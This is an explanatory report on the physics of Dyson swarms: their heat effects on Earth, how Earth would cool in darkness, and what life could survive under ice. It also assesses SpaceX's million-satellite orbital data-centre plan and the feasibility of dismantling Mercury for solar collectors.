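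These uncertainties could change the average temperature by many degrees, but they would not affect the basic energy balance. The infrared would not help plants, which cannot use it for photosynthesis.

### When the warmth would not reach Earth

Collectors at L1 would radiate heat in all directions, and less than two parts in 100,000 of it would reach Earth, because Earth would fill so little of the view around them. The Snowball threshold therefore applies to them in full. Collectors orbiting at 550 km would send Earth about 30% of their heat, because Earth fills about 30% of the view around them (arithmetic).

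A flat swarm around the Sun would leave Earth much colder than an even one. The belt described earlier hides the Sun from Earth while absorbing only 0.7% of the Sun's output, so it has only that 0.7% to give off as heat. Its radiators would spread this heat far above and below the plane of Earth's orbit. Even though the belt would radiate everything it absorbed, Earth would receive between 1 and 2% of its usual power and would be dark and frozen.

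The builders could also send energy out of the solar system. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a NASA workshop report, identifies coherent transmissions, such as laser beams, as a special case in which the amount of waste heat depends on the technology's efficiency. A swarm that used lasers to push spacecraft to other stars could send away a large share of the Sun's output in narrow beams. By Wright's formula, an ideal machine at Mercury's distance could turn 89% of sunlight into useful work. If all of that energy left the solar system, only the other 11% would remain as heat to warm Earth.

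Taking planets apart would similarly use up energy, because some of the power goes into lifting matter out of the planet's gravity. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would absorb the Sun's whole output for 800 years. Few other projects would let a swarm store energy for centuries.

One informal estimate from an online discussion puts Earth's average temperature at about −60 °C if a swarm re-radiates two-thirds of the energy it collects, based on the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their collectors. This seems too cold. If Earth absorbed all of that infrared, it would settle at about −22 °C. It would be near −60 °C if the swarm re-radiated one-third of the energy, or if Earth reflected half the infrared, which is unlikely. Both figures assume that the rest of the energy never becomes heat inside Earth's orbit. If machines in the swarm used the electricity,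 Earth would receive the remaining third as well.

The table gives the temperature at which a fully absorbing Earth would radiate as much heat as it receives at each level of heating. It leaves out any remaining sunlight and the heat stored in the oceans.

| What happens to the Sun's energy | Heat reaching Earth, on average | Balance temperature |
|---|---|---|
| All becomes waste heat, radiated evenly | 340 W/m² | 5 °C |
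| One-third leaves in other forms | 227 W/m² | −22 °C |
| Two-thirds leaves in other forms | 113 W/m² | −62 °C |
| 89% leaves in other forms | 37 W/m² | −113 °C |
| A thin belt at Mercury's distance blocks Earth's share | About 5 W/m² | About −180 °C |
| No light or heat reaches Earth | 0.09 W/m², from Earth's interior | −237 °C |

The direction in which the collectors radiate heat could matter as much as the amount. Engineers often mount a spacecraft's radiators edge-on to the Sun so that they do not absorb sunlight. If a swarm's radiators were also parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit, with their faces to the north and south, they would send almost no heat towards Earth. The builders might choose this arrangement for engineering reasons, without considering Earth.

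Mirrors give off very little heat because they absorb very little light. If they directed sunlight to a few distant power stations, the heat would come from the stations, which might be too far away to warm Earth. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) describes an extreme thought experiment in which a shell reflects all sunlight back at the Sun. The trapped energy makes the Sun swell and can cool its centre, so that it burns its fuel more slowly and lasts much longer. The paper does not claim that such a shell is practical. But builders who wanted to save the Sun's fuel would have a reason to release neither light nor heat, and Earth would freeze if it lay outside the shell.

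### Why a swarm beyond Earth's orbit could overheat it

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but its heat would add to the warming from the Sun. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied this problem for a sphere made of solar cells. He calculated the cells' temperature from the balance between the radiation they absorb and emit, and then the sphere's effect on Earth. He concluded that only a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth continue while keeping the cells cool enough to work well. Such a sphere would still warm Earth, which would need some form of temperature control.

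According to pv magazine, the cells in his model are "grey" on the inside, meaning they absorb only part of the radiation that hits them, and have a black outer layer that helps them lose heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, they reach about 400 kelvin and convert at most 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

Reports of the paper differ on the location of the swarm that would warm Earth by 140 kelvin. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit, Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse* puts the swarm near the orbit, and Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts it inside. Peters links the warming to a sphere beyond Earth's orbit, and conservation of energy supports that reading. A complete swarm inside the orbit could at most double the power Earth receives, which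 would raise the balance temperature from 278 kelvin to 331, a warming of 53 kelvin.

Just outside Earth's orbit, the figure of 140 kelvin follows almost exactly. The collectors there must each radiate 1,361 watts per square metre outwards, which takes a temperature of 394 kelvin. Earth would be inside a closed shell at that temperature, like food in an oven, with heat arriving from every direction, day and night (arithmetic):

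- Sunlight, averaged over Earth's surface: 340 W/m²
- Infrared from the shell: 1,361 W/m²
- Total: 1,701 W/m², five times the sunlight alone
- New temperature: 278 × 5^¼ = 416 kelvin
- Warming: 138 kelvin

Making the inner surface of a complete shell a poor emitter of infrared would not prevent this. Such a surface also reflects infrared well, so the radiation would build up inside until it was as strong as it would be with a good emitter. Larger radiators on the outside would help, because they would let the whole shell run cooler.

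The heating weakens slowly as the shell's distance from the Sun increases. A warm, moist atmosphere like Earth's can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space. If Earth absorbs more than that, its surface heats up until the oceans evaporate. It now absorbs 238, so an extra 50 or so could be too much. A complete, evenly warm shell adds 1,361 ÷ R² watts per square metre, where R is its distance from the Sun in AU, so it would have to be at about Jupiter's distance or beyond to stay within the limit (this report's calculation). Dyson's layer, at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would add 340. Earth would still have daylight, but its oceans would evaporate unless the builders made the shell much cooler or left large gaps in it.

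Peters suggests a partial swarm instead, at 2.13 AU. It would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, which works out to nearly twice the mass of the Moon, spread about 0.2 millimetres thick. He finds that the swarm would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin.

This result seems to depend on which way the collectors radiate their heat. Each square metre of collector at 2.13 AU catches 300 watts and turns about 54 of them into electricity. If half the remaining heat went inwards, Earth would receive an extra 27 watts per square metre and warm by almost 8 kelvin, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. To keep the warming below 3 kelvin, no more than about a fifth of the heat could leave through the Sun-facing side (arithmetic). The black outer layer in Peters's design would help. In a partial swarm,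 a poorly emitting inner surface would help too, because infrared that reflects off it can escape through the gaps.

Peters told pv magazine that all the relevant questions came down to conservation of energy, so his estimate of 3 °C of warming may leave out the feedbacks from water vapour and ice. If it does, the true warming could be around 7 °C. A sunshade could cancel this warming, but only by blocking several per cent of Earth's sunlight.

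### How fast Earth would cool in total darkness

Now suppose that neither light nor infrared reaches Earth. The time it takes to cool depends on how much heat each part of the planet has stored. Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre to space, and the ocean would at first lose about 280 for each square metre of its own surface (arithmetic):

- **Land and the air above it:** 1.3 × 10⁷ joules cool one square metre by one degree. Far from the sea, the temperature falls by about 1.6 °C a day and passes below freezing in about ten days.
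- **Top 100 metres of the ocean:** 4.1 × 10⁸ joules per degree. Cooling from 18 °C to the freezing point of seawater takes about a year.
- **Whole ocean, 3,700 metres deep on average:** 1.5 × 10¹⁰ joules per degree. Cooling from its average of 4.35 °C to the freezing point takes about 11 years.

These estimates treat each part separately, but winds carry heat from the sea to the land, and cold surface water sinks. In *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, Marotzke and Botzet (2007) simulated the whole process in an earlier, more detailed version of the Hamburg experiments. They cut sunlight to 0.01% of normal in a single step.

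The area of sea ice nearly doubled within a few months, then barely changed for about five years while the ocean mixed from top to bottom. This mixing made the Atlantic's overturning current about ten times stronger than it is today. The ocean released heat at nearly 100 million billion watts, over four-fifths of what Earth normally radiates to space. Some of this heat slowed the cooling of the land.

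| Time in darkness | What happens in the simulation |
|---|---|
| About 5 years | Land averages −20 °C or colder almost everywhere |
| About 10 years | The whole ocean has cooled below 0 °C, and the tropical seas begin to freeze |
| 15 years | Ice covers every ocean |
| 18 years | Land averages below −100 °C almost everywhere |

A little sunlight would not delay the freezing much. Voigt and Marotzke found that the oceans froze over within 20 years at 25% of normal sunlight.

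In the simulation, Earth could recover from about a decade of darkness. Marotzke and Botzet restored full sunlight after 12 years, when ice covered two-thirds of the ocean, and nearly all of it melted within 25 years. When they began to restore the light after 19 years, the ocean stayed frozen, even though their model limits sea ice to a thickness of about 8 metres, which in effect adds some heat to the water below. For people, restoring sunlight after 12 years would be much too late, because nothing would have grown outdoors in that time.

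### Whether Earth's own heat could keep water liquid

Earth's interior gives off about 47 terawatts of heat, left over from the planet's formation or released by radioactive decay. That is about 1/3,700 of the sunlight Earth receives now. With only this heat, the surface would settle near −237 °C once the oceans and upper rock had lost their stored heat. The air would begin to liquefy at about −190 °C, probably within a thousand years (arithmetic), and then freeze into a layer roughly 10 metres deep.

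Water under the ice would last much longer, because thick ice insulates it. *The Steppenwolf* (2011), a study of planets that drift between stars, describes what happens to such an ocean. The ice thickens until the heat escaping through it matches the heat rising from below, or until no liquid water remains. For Earth, with ice that conducts better as it gets colder (arithmetic):

- Heat from the interior: 47 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 0.092 W/m²
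- Thickness at balance: 650 × ln(271 ÷ 36) ÷ 0.092 = 14,000 m, or 14 km

The ocean is only 3.7 km deep on average, so most of it would eventually freeze to the bottom. This would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 years, calculated by the same method. Liquid water might then remain only where unusually large amounts of heat come through the seabed.

Published work leaves open the possibility that Earth would keep some liquid water under its ice. *Structure of Surface-H2O Layers of Ice-covered Planets with High-pressure Ice* (2013) notes that an Earth-sized planet without a star could have liquid water under its ice if its interior supplied considerable heat. Planets of at least four Earth masses would have liquid water however little starlight they received. *The Steppenwolf* cites a 2000 study by Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams, who argued that a rocky planet like Earth could keep an ocean if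 the ice above it was thick enough.

In *The Frozen Earth*, Adams and Laughlin (1999) considered a different disaster, in which a passing star disrupts the solar system and throws Earth out of its orbit. According to *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (2023), their full study found that Earth's surface would take roughly a million years to freeze over completely. This seems to conflict with the 15 years in the climate simulation. A million years is far too long for ice to cover the sea surface, but it is a more plausible time for the oceans to freeze to the bottom. Their thermal model also included no assumptions about the atmosphere, so the simulation by Marotzke and Botzet is much better evidence on the first decades.

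### What could live without the Sun

The best-known candidates live around hydrothermal vents, cracks in the seabed that release hot, mineral-rich water. Microbes there get energy from chemicals such as hydrogen and hydrogen sulphide, and animals such as tube worms live off the microbes. *Future trajectories of the Solar System* reports that Laughlin and Adams expected life to continue at the vents and deep underground. The University of Michigan quotes the researchers' suggestion that life elsewhere in the galaxy may be most likely to develop in oceans under ice.

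Vent animals would be less secure than the microbes. Most of them depend on oxygen dissolved in the seawater, which came from photosynthesis. The ocean holds about four times the oxygen needed to break down all the organic matter dissolved in it (arithmetic), so the animals might survive for thousands of years after the last algae died, but their oxygen would eventually run out. Microbes that make methane from hydrogen and carbon dioxide need no oxygen and could continue for as long as they had liquid water.

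People would need sealed, heated shelters with their own power and food, and after some centuries they would also have to make or store their own air. Nuclear or geothermal plants could supply a small population, but only if people finished the shelters before outdoor work became impossible.

Microbes deep in rock would have the most time before they froze. Some live several kilometres down on hydrogen that forms when water reacts with minerals or is split by natural radioactivity. Cold spreads through rock so slowly that it would take about 30,000 years to reach a depth of 1 km and nearly 300,000 years to reach 3 km (arithmetic). The crust under the continents would eventually freeze to a depth of about 10 km. The rock just below would still be warm enough for microbes, but it has few water-filled cracks for them to live in, and they would have to spread down to it as the rock above froze.

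## How close do today's plans for satellites come to dimming Earth?

Starmind, the largest satellite network that any regulator has approved, would block about one millionth of Earth's sunlight. The Sun's own output varies by roughly a thousand times that much over its eleven-year cycle. Starmind is SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would run AI computing in orbit. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has also described building satellites on the Moon at a rate that could noticeably dim Earth within a few years, but the factories for that do not exist.

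### What SpaceX has permission to build

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied for approval of a system of orbital data centers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all its star's power. The step would be very small, since a million satellites would catch about 10¹² watts of sunlight, or one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output (arithmetic).

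The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026, with conditions. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists four that it must meet to keep the authorisation:

| Date | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
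| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX told investors in May that it could begin deploying satellites as early as 2028, much earlier than the first deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). For comparison, its Starlink internet network, the largest in orbit, had just over 11,000 satellites when the FCC made its decision.

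The permission requires SpaceX to file a final plan for preventing debris above 600 km before it puts any of the satellites there. In a letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) lists six groups of orbits between 550 and 1,002 km, and the two groups below 600 km have room for at most 199,880 satellites. About four-fifths of the million satellites therefore still depend on that filing.

The same letter gives each satellite a mass of 3,000 kilograms and a total area of 800 square metres, including 100 for the body and radiator. These figures are still changing, and Mediasat reports a mass of up to 4,000 kilograms. In June, The Straits Times' *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data centre satellite* reported an average computing load of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives the solar panels a peak output of 250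 kilowatts, and the calculation below uses that higher figure.

### How much sunlight a million satellites would block

Suppose the panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity (arithmetic):

- Panel area of one satellite: 250,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.25) = 735 m²
- Panel area of a million: 735 km², about the size of Singapore
- Share of Earth's disc: 735 km² ÷ 127.5 million km² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁶

The result agrees well with SpaceX's letter, which leaves about 700 square metres for the panels. The radiators add almost nothing, because SpaceX plans to hold them edge-on to the Sun.

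SpaceX's planned satellites could block at most six millionths of the sunlight headed for Earth, and only if all of them were in front of Earth at once. The company plans to put about half of them in orbits tilted 30° to the equator, and roughly a third of those would be between Earth and the Sun at any moment.

The other half would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and turn by about one degree a day, so they keep nearly the same angle to the Sun all year. Mediasat reports that SpaceX chose these orbits to keep each satellite in sunlight for as long as possible. The best orbit for this runs above the line between day and night, where a satellite's shadow misses the planet.

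Because Earth's axis is tilted, some satellites in a ring of these satellites would pass between Earth and the Sun for two to three months around one of the solstices. At the peak, about a fifth of the ring would be in front of Earth. For the rest of the year, the ring would block no sunlight from reaching the ground (arithmetic).

The average dimming therefore comes almost entirely from the other half of the network:

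- Panels in front of Earth: 500,000 × 735 m² × ⅓ = 122 km²
- Dimming: 122 km² ÷ 127.5 million km² = 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001%

A permanent loss of that size would eventually cool Earth by less than 0.0002 °C if nothing offset it. The solar cycle changes Earth's sunlight by about 0.08%, roughly 800 times as much. To dim Earth by 1% from low orbit, SpaceX would need almost six billion of these satellites, with a combined mass of about 17 billion tonnes.

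The satellites might not cool Earth even by that tiny amount. They would block 0.17 terawatts of sunlight, but about a quarter of their waste heat, or about 0.25 terawatts of infrared, would reach Earth. The surplus comes from the sun-synchronous satellites, which catch light that would have missed Earth and send some of it down as heat. If anything, Starmind would warm the planet, though far too little to measure (arithmetic).

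Experts have raised much more immediate concerns. Roohi Dalal of the American Astronomical Society told CBS News in *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* that the satellites would hinder the search for asteroids that might hit Earth. In the same report, David Sandalow, an energy researcher at Columbia University, warned that the satellites could outnumber the visible stars and might deplete the ozone layer. Rival companies and the US Government Accountability Office have raised the risk of collisions and debris. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX sets a goal of making the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and promises to study their effect on the atmosphere as the network grows. The astronomers object that the licence does not formally require SpaceX to coordinate with them.

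### Whether anyone will build it

Starmind's satellites would last about five years, so keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 new ones every year. At three tonnes each, that is 600,000 tonnes a year, or 4,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket carrying 150 tonnes at a time. SpaceX would therefore have to launch about eleven times a day for as long as the network existed.

That is far beyond what the company can do today. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle advanced AI, reports that US launch sites were approved for only 145 Starship launches a year. At 50 satellites per launch, the network would level off at about 36,000, well short of the 100,000 that the FCC wants by 2035. Regulators would probably raise the limit if the rocket were ready. As of May, Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had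 never recovered its upper stage. SpaceX has since caught one at its Texas launchpad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), although the booster from that flight exploded.

Reuse matters so much because the economic case depends on the price of launch. A panel in constant sunlight produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, but somebody has to pay to put it there. Forethought puts today's price at about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that Starship could bring this down to about $93 if each rocket flew 10 times, and to $51 if each flew 25 times. The group then compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

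| Where and how | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, off the grid with solar, batteries and gas | $36.8–42.5 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Every row includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers make the equipment 17% and 54% lighter than it is on Earth, so cheap launch alone is not quite enough.

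Forethought argues that cooling doesn't rule the idea out, though people often say it does because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, but they date from the 1990s and run cold. The group estimates that thin carbon-fibre panels at 20–40 °C could shed 170 watts or more per kilogram, which would make cooling 2–5% of the total cost. Nobody has flown such panels at the necessary scale.

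SpaceX's design leaves little margin for cooling. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026), each satellite has up to 110 square metres of radiators. If both faces radiate perfectly, they have to run at about 40 °C to shed 120 kilowatts and at 58 °C to shed 150 (arithmetic). Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40–60 °C. Shedding the panels' full output of 250 kilowatts would require about 103 °C, which is hotter than the chips can tolerate. Either the computers will use much less than the panels' peak output, or the radiators will have to be larger.

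Broken chips are a more serious problem, because technicians can't replace them in orbit as they do on Earth. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a satellite loses about 38% of its computing power in five years. The links between satellites are also too slow for training large AI models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Early orbital data centres would therefore mostly run models that are already trained.

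Forethought concludes that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could take much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. This forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. Its scenarios vary widely. In the slow one, rockets launch about 4 gigawatts during 2031, while in the fast one up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. Even 100 gigawatts would need only about 300 square kilometres of panels like Starmind's (arithmetic).

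Other analysts are more sceptical. The space engineer Andrew McCalip told CBS News that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth. His totals probably leave out the chips, since Forethought's figure for computing hardware alone is higher than his total for Earth. The astrophysicist Adam Becker said that orbit would still be two or three times as expensive even with very generous assumptions, including a solution to the heat problem. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Sandalow worries about the ozone layer but found no insurmountable technical barrier in the medium to long term.

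Most of this disagreement comes down to whether Starship becomes as reusable as SpaceX's older Falcon rocket, whose boosters typically fly about 15 times. If it does, Forethought's estimates seem reasonable. If it doesn't, McCalip's and Becker's conclusions look about right, and Starmind will probably never approach a million satellites.

SpaceX's competitors are working at a much smaller scale, and none of their projects would block a measurable amount of sunlight. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly tight clusters of satellites along the line between day and night. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia processor in 2025, and hopes to eventually attach 40-megawatt modules to a large central structure. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. Blue Origin and Aetherflux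 also have plans.

### Musk's proposals to control sunlight

Musk has suggested dimming Earth on purpose. On 3 November 2025 he wrote on X that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites "would be able to prevent global warming by making tiny adjustments" to the sunlight that reaches Earth. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Block Out the Sun* reports that another user asked how this could be precise and fair, given the seasons and the likely conflicts over who controls it. Musk answered "Yes" and added that tiny adjustments could also prevent global cooling.

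Dimming Earth by even 1.1%, enough to cancel the heating from greenhouse gases so far, would require some 1.7 million square kilometres of collectors at L1, about 2,300 times the panel area of the whole Starmind network. If all of Starmind's panels could somehow stay in front of Earth, they would cool it by about a thousandth of a degree (arithmetic).

Musk returned to the idea around the start of September 2026. According to Webull, he was replying to a post which suggested that a superintelligent Dyson swarm might be the most practical way to cool the planet. Business Today (2026) quotes him as answering that "sentient satellites" launched to the Lagrange points by machines on the Moon could solve global warming for about a billion years. Of the five Lagrange points, only L1 lies between the Sun and Earth. Because the Sun will be about 10% brighter in a billion years, a shade there would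 eventually have to cover around 14 million square kilometres.

The reaction was mostly negative. Gizmodo, without naming any scientists, reports that experts consider such a scheme unrealistic and dangerous. These experts estimate that it would cost trillions of dollars and warn that it could cause unintended climate changes and international conflict. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun writes that mainstream scientists treat the subject as taboo, which is an exaggeration, given how many climate modellers and engineers have worked on sunshades. Unlike those engineers, Musk has not offered a design, and Gizmodo notes that he has announced no plan for SpaceX to build such satellites.

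His plans for power could have a similar effect. In late 2025 Musk also wrote that factories on the Moon could launch 100 terawatts of AI satellites a year, using a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket. With panels as efficient as those assumed for Starmind (arithmetic):

- Panels added each year: 10¹⁴ W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.25) = 2.9 × 10¹¹ m², or 294,000 km², about the area of Italy
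- Share of Earth's disc: 294,000 km² ÷ 127.5 million km² = 0.23%

Each year's production would equal 400 Starmind networks and could generate about five times as much power as humanity used in 2019. If these satellites also lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 1.5 million square kilometres. At L1 it would dim Earth by about 1%, enough to cool the planet by 1.5–1.8 °C. If the satellites lasted for decades instead, the dimming would reach 4% after about 21 years, which is the low end of the range in which Earth might freeze over.

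The same fleet spread evenly through low orbit would dim Earth by about 0.35%. If it orbited above the line between day and night, it would block almost no sunlight but would send roughly 1 watt per square metre of heat down to Earth, more than a third of what greenhouse gases now add. At this scale, an operator who cared only about power could warm or cool Earth through the choice of orbit.

Nobody is close to this rate of production. At Starmind's ratio of mass to power, 100 terawatts of satellites would weigh 1.2 billion tonnes, more than half as much as all the steel the world makes in a year. The Moon has no factories, so the plan depends on an industry there that could build most of what it needs to expand.

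## How fast could a swarm around the Sun be built?

If machines started with one square kilometre of solar panels and doubled that area every eight months, they could surround the Sun in about 40 years. If each doubling took two years, they would need about 110 years. Sunlight could supply the energy for either pace. Heat and self-replication are harder limits. Dismantling a planet too quickly would generate enough heat to melt the machinery on it, and nobody has built an industry that can copy itself without people.

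### The plan to take Mercury apart

The best-known estimate comes from a paper about aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and they needed a power source for the launches. They chose a Dyson swarm made from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. They assume that half of the planet becomes reflective surface, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun:

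0.5 × 3.3022 × 10²³ kg ÷ 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m²

This is the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which they consider ample. They expect the real collectors to be mirrors made of much thinner film, supported by a network of struts, that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes (arithmetic). The builders would not have the Sun's output at the start, so they would begin with a small power supply and use each batch of collectors to lift the material for the next. The model rests on five assumptions:

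- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that strikes a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, refining and losses.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit.

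On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

### Where the growth rate comes from

The growth rate follows from what one square metre of collector can do in a year at Mercury's distance from the Sun (arithmetic):

- Sunlight received: 9,090 W
- Power delivered to Mercury: 9,090 ÷ 3 = 3,030 W
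- Power for lifting: 3,030 ÷ 10 = 303 W
- Material lifted in a year: 303 W × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ÷ 9 × 10⁶ J/kg = 1,060 kg
- New collector from that material: 1,060 × 0.5 ÷ 3.92 = 135 m²

Each kilogram of mined rock, once half of it has become a collector, therefore supplies the power to lift about 135 more kilograms every year. A collector earns back the energy needed to replace it in under three days. The swarm cannot double every three days, however, because newly lifted rock does nothing for five years. If A is the area of working collectors and t is the time in years, then:

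dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

The area added today depends on the area that was working five years ago. After the first few cycles the growth becomes smoothly exponential, at a rate g that satisfies:

g = 135 × e^(−5g)

Solving for g gives about 0.985 a year, so the swarm grows 2.7-fold each year and doubles every 8.4 months. It can grow this fast even though each collector takes five years to make, because the builders start new batches before earlier ones finish. In five years the swarm grows nearly 140-fold.

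Solving the equation directly from the first square kilometre, with Mercury's gravity weakening as it shrinks, gives 35 years to remove the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg do not print the equation behind their figure, so the reason for the four-year difference is unclear. In either case, the last material needs five years of processing after it leaves Mercury, so the swarm would be complete after about 40 years.

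They write that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. This is true of the energy figures, but the time from rock to working collector matters a great deal (arithmetic):

| Time from rock to working collector | Doubling time | Mercury gone | Swarm complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years | 11 years |
| 5 years | 8.4 months | 35 years | 40 years |
| 20 years | 2.3 years | 110 years | 130 years |

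Removing Mercury would take 58 years if each kilogram required ten times as much energy to lift and refine, but about 240 years if the five-year delay were ten times as long. The size of the first array also has little effect. Starting with a hundredth of a square kilometre would add less than five years.

### Could the power reach Mercury?

By the time the last of Mercury's rock left, the collectors would be sending about 5.6 × 10²³ watts to the planet (arithmetic). Spread over Mercury's original surface, that power would be more than a hundred times what an equal area of the Sun's surface emits.

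In an online discussion of the model, one critic objected that this would break the second law of thermodynamics. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make sunlight more intense at its target than it is at the Sun's surface. If one could, the target would become hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy.

The critic was right about mirrors but badly wrong about the size of the gap. He put the most that mirrors could deliver at about 10¹⁵ watts, a billion times too little for the model, because he used a wrong ratio between the sizes of the Sun and Mercury. The correct limit is much higher (arithmetic):

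- Sun's radius ÷ Mercury's radius: 6.957 × 10⁸ m ÷ 2.44 × 10⁶ m = 285
- Most power that mirrors could deliver: 3.83 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 285² = 4.7 × 10²¹ W

Mirrors would therefore fall short by a factor of about 120, and only in the last five years or so of mining.

Sandberg replied that the model relies on collectors that would turn sunlight into electricity, not on mirrors aimed at Mercury. The collectors might send the energy to the planet as microwaves, which antennas there would turn back into electricity. Each conversion would lose some energy, but far less than a factor of a thousand.

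This answers the objection because the second law limits how far heat can be concentrated, and electricity and laser beams are not heat. A collector that converts a third of its sunlight sheds the other two-thirds into space as waste heat, and this loss allows it to concentrate the converted third. Physicists similarly use grid-powered lasers to make small targets far hotter than the Sun's surface.

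Aiming the beams is also possible in principle. A microwave transmitter 58 million kilometres from Mercury, working at a wavelength of 12 centimetres, would have to be about 3.5 kilometres across to keep its beam no wider than the planet. An infrared laser could be about 3 centimetres across (arithmetic).

### Why Mercury would melt

Getting rid of the heat is a much more serious problem. Only a tenth of the delivered power would leave with the launched rock, and most of the rest would end up as heat at the surface. The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's whole output went into heating Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away.

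That is more than the model requires. When the last rock leaves Mercury, most of the collectors are still in production, so the working ones send the planet only about 0.15% of the Sun's output. Even this would heat the surface to about 19,000 kelvin (arithmetic). Mercury's rock and metal melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which the essay lists as the material with the highest melting point, melts at about 4,000.

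The essay therefore picks a temperature that machinery might survive and asks how long the job would take at that limit. It assumes that half the power lifts rock and the other half becomes heat, which is far more efficient than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The times below apply the same method (arithmetic):

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time to remove Mercury | Time to remove 1% of it |
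|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 13,400 years | 220 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | 840 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 3 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 52 years | 10 months |

The times for the whole planet should be two-thirds longer, because Mercury would have less surface to radiate heat from as it shrank. Ordinary electronics fail well below 1,000 kelvin, so even the times in the top row assume unusually heat-resistant machines or very good cooling. With the original split of power, up to nine times as much power would become heat as would go into lifting, so every time in the table would be up to nine times longer.

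So the published figure of 31 years cannot be right for a whole planet, at least if the machinery on its surface has to stay solid. In the model, the surface would reach the 2,000-kelvin limit about nine years before the end of that period, when less than 0.01% of Mercury had been mined. After that, the builders could mine only at a steady rate.

The last column of the table is much more encouraging for the builders. One per cent of Mercury would be enough for a swarm with 1% coverage, or for a complete swarm if the collectors weighed about 40 grams per square metre instead of 3.92 kilograms. The builders could also do most of the refining in orbit. If the launchers on the ground wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into the rock, the builders could remove 1% of Mercury in 22 years without heating the surface above 1,000 kelvin (arithmetic).

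### Ways around the heat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several more exotic remedies, few of which look promising. Tungsten barges could carry launchers across the lava, but the receivers for the beamed power would probably get hotter than anything else, and they could not be made of tungsten alone. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would help only briefly. Even if the heat spread evenly, the power at the end of the model would warm all of Mercury by nearly 300 kelvin a day (arithmetic). It would not spread evenly, because heat travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade.

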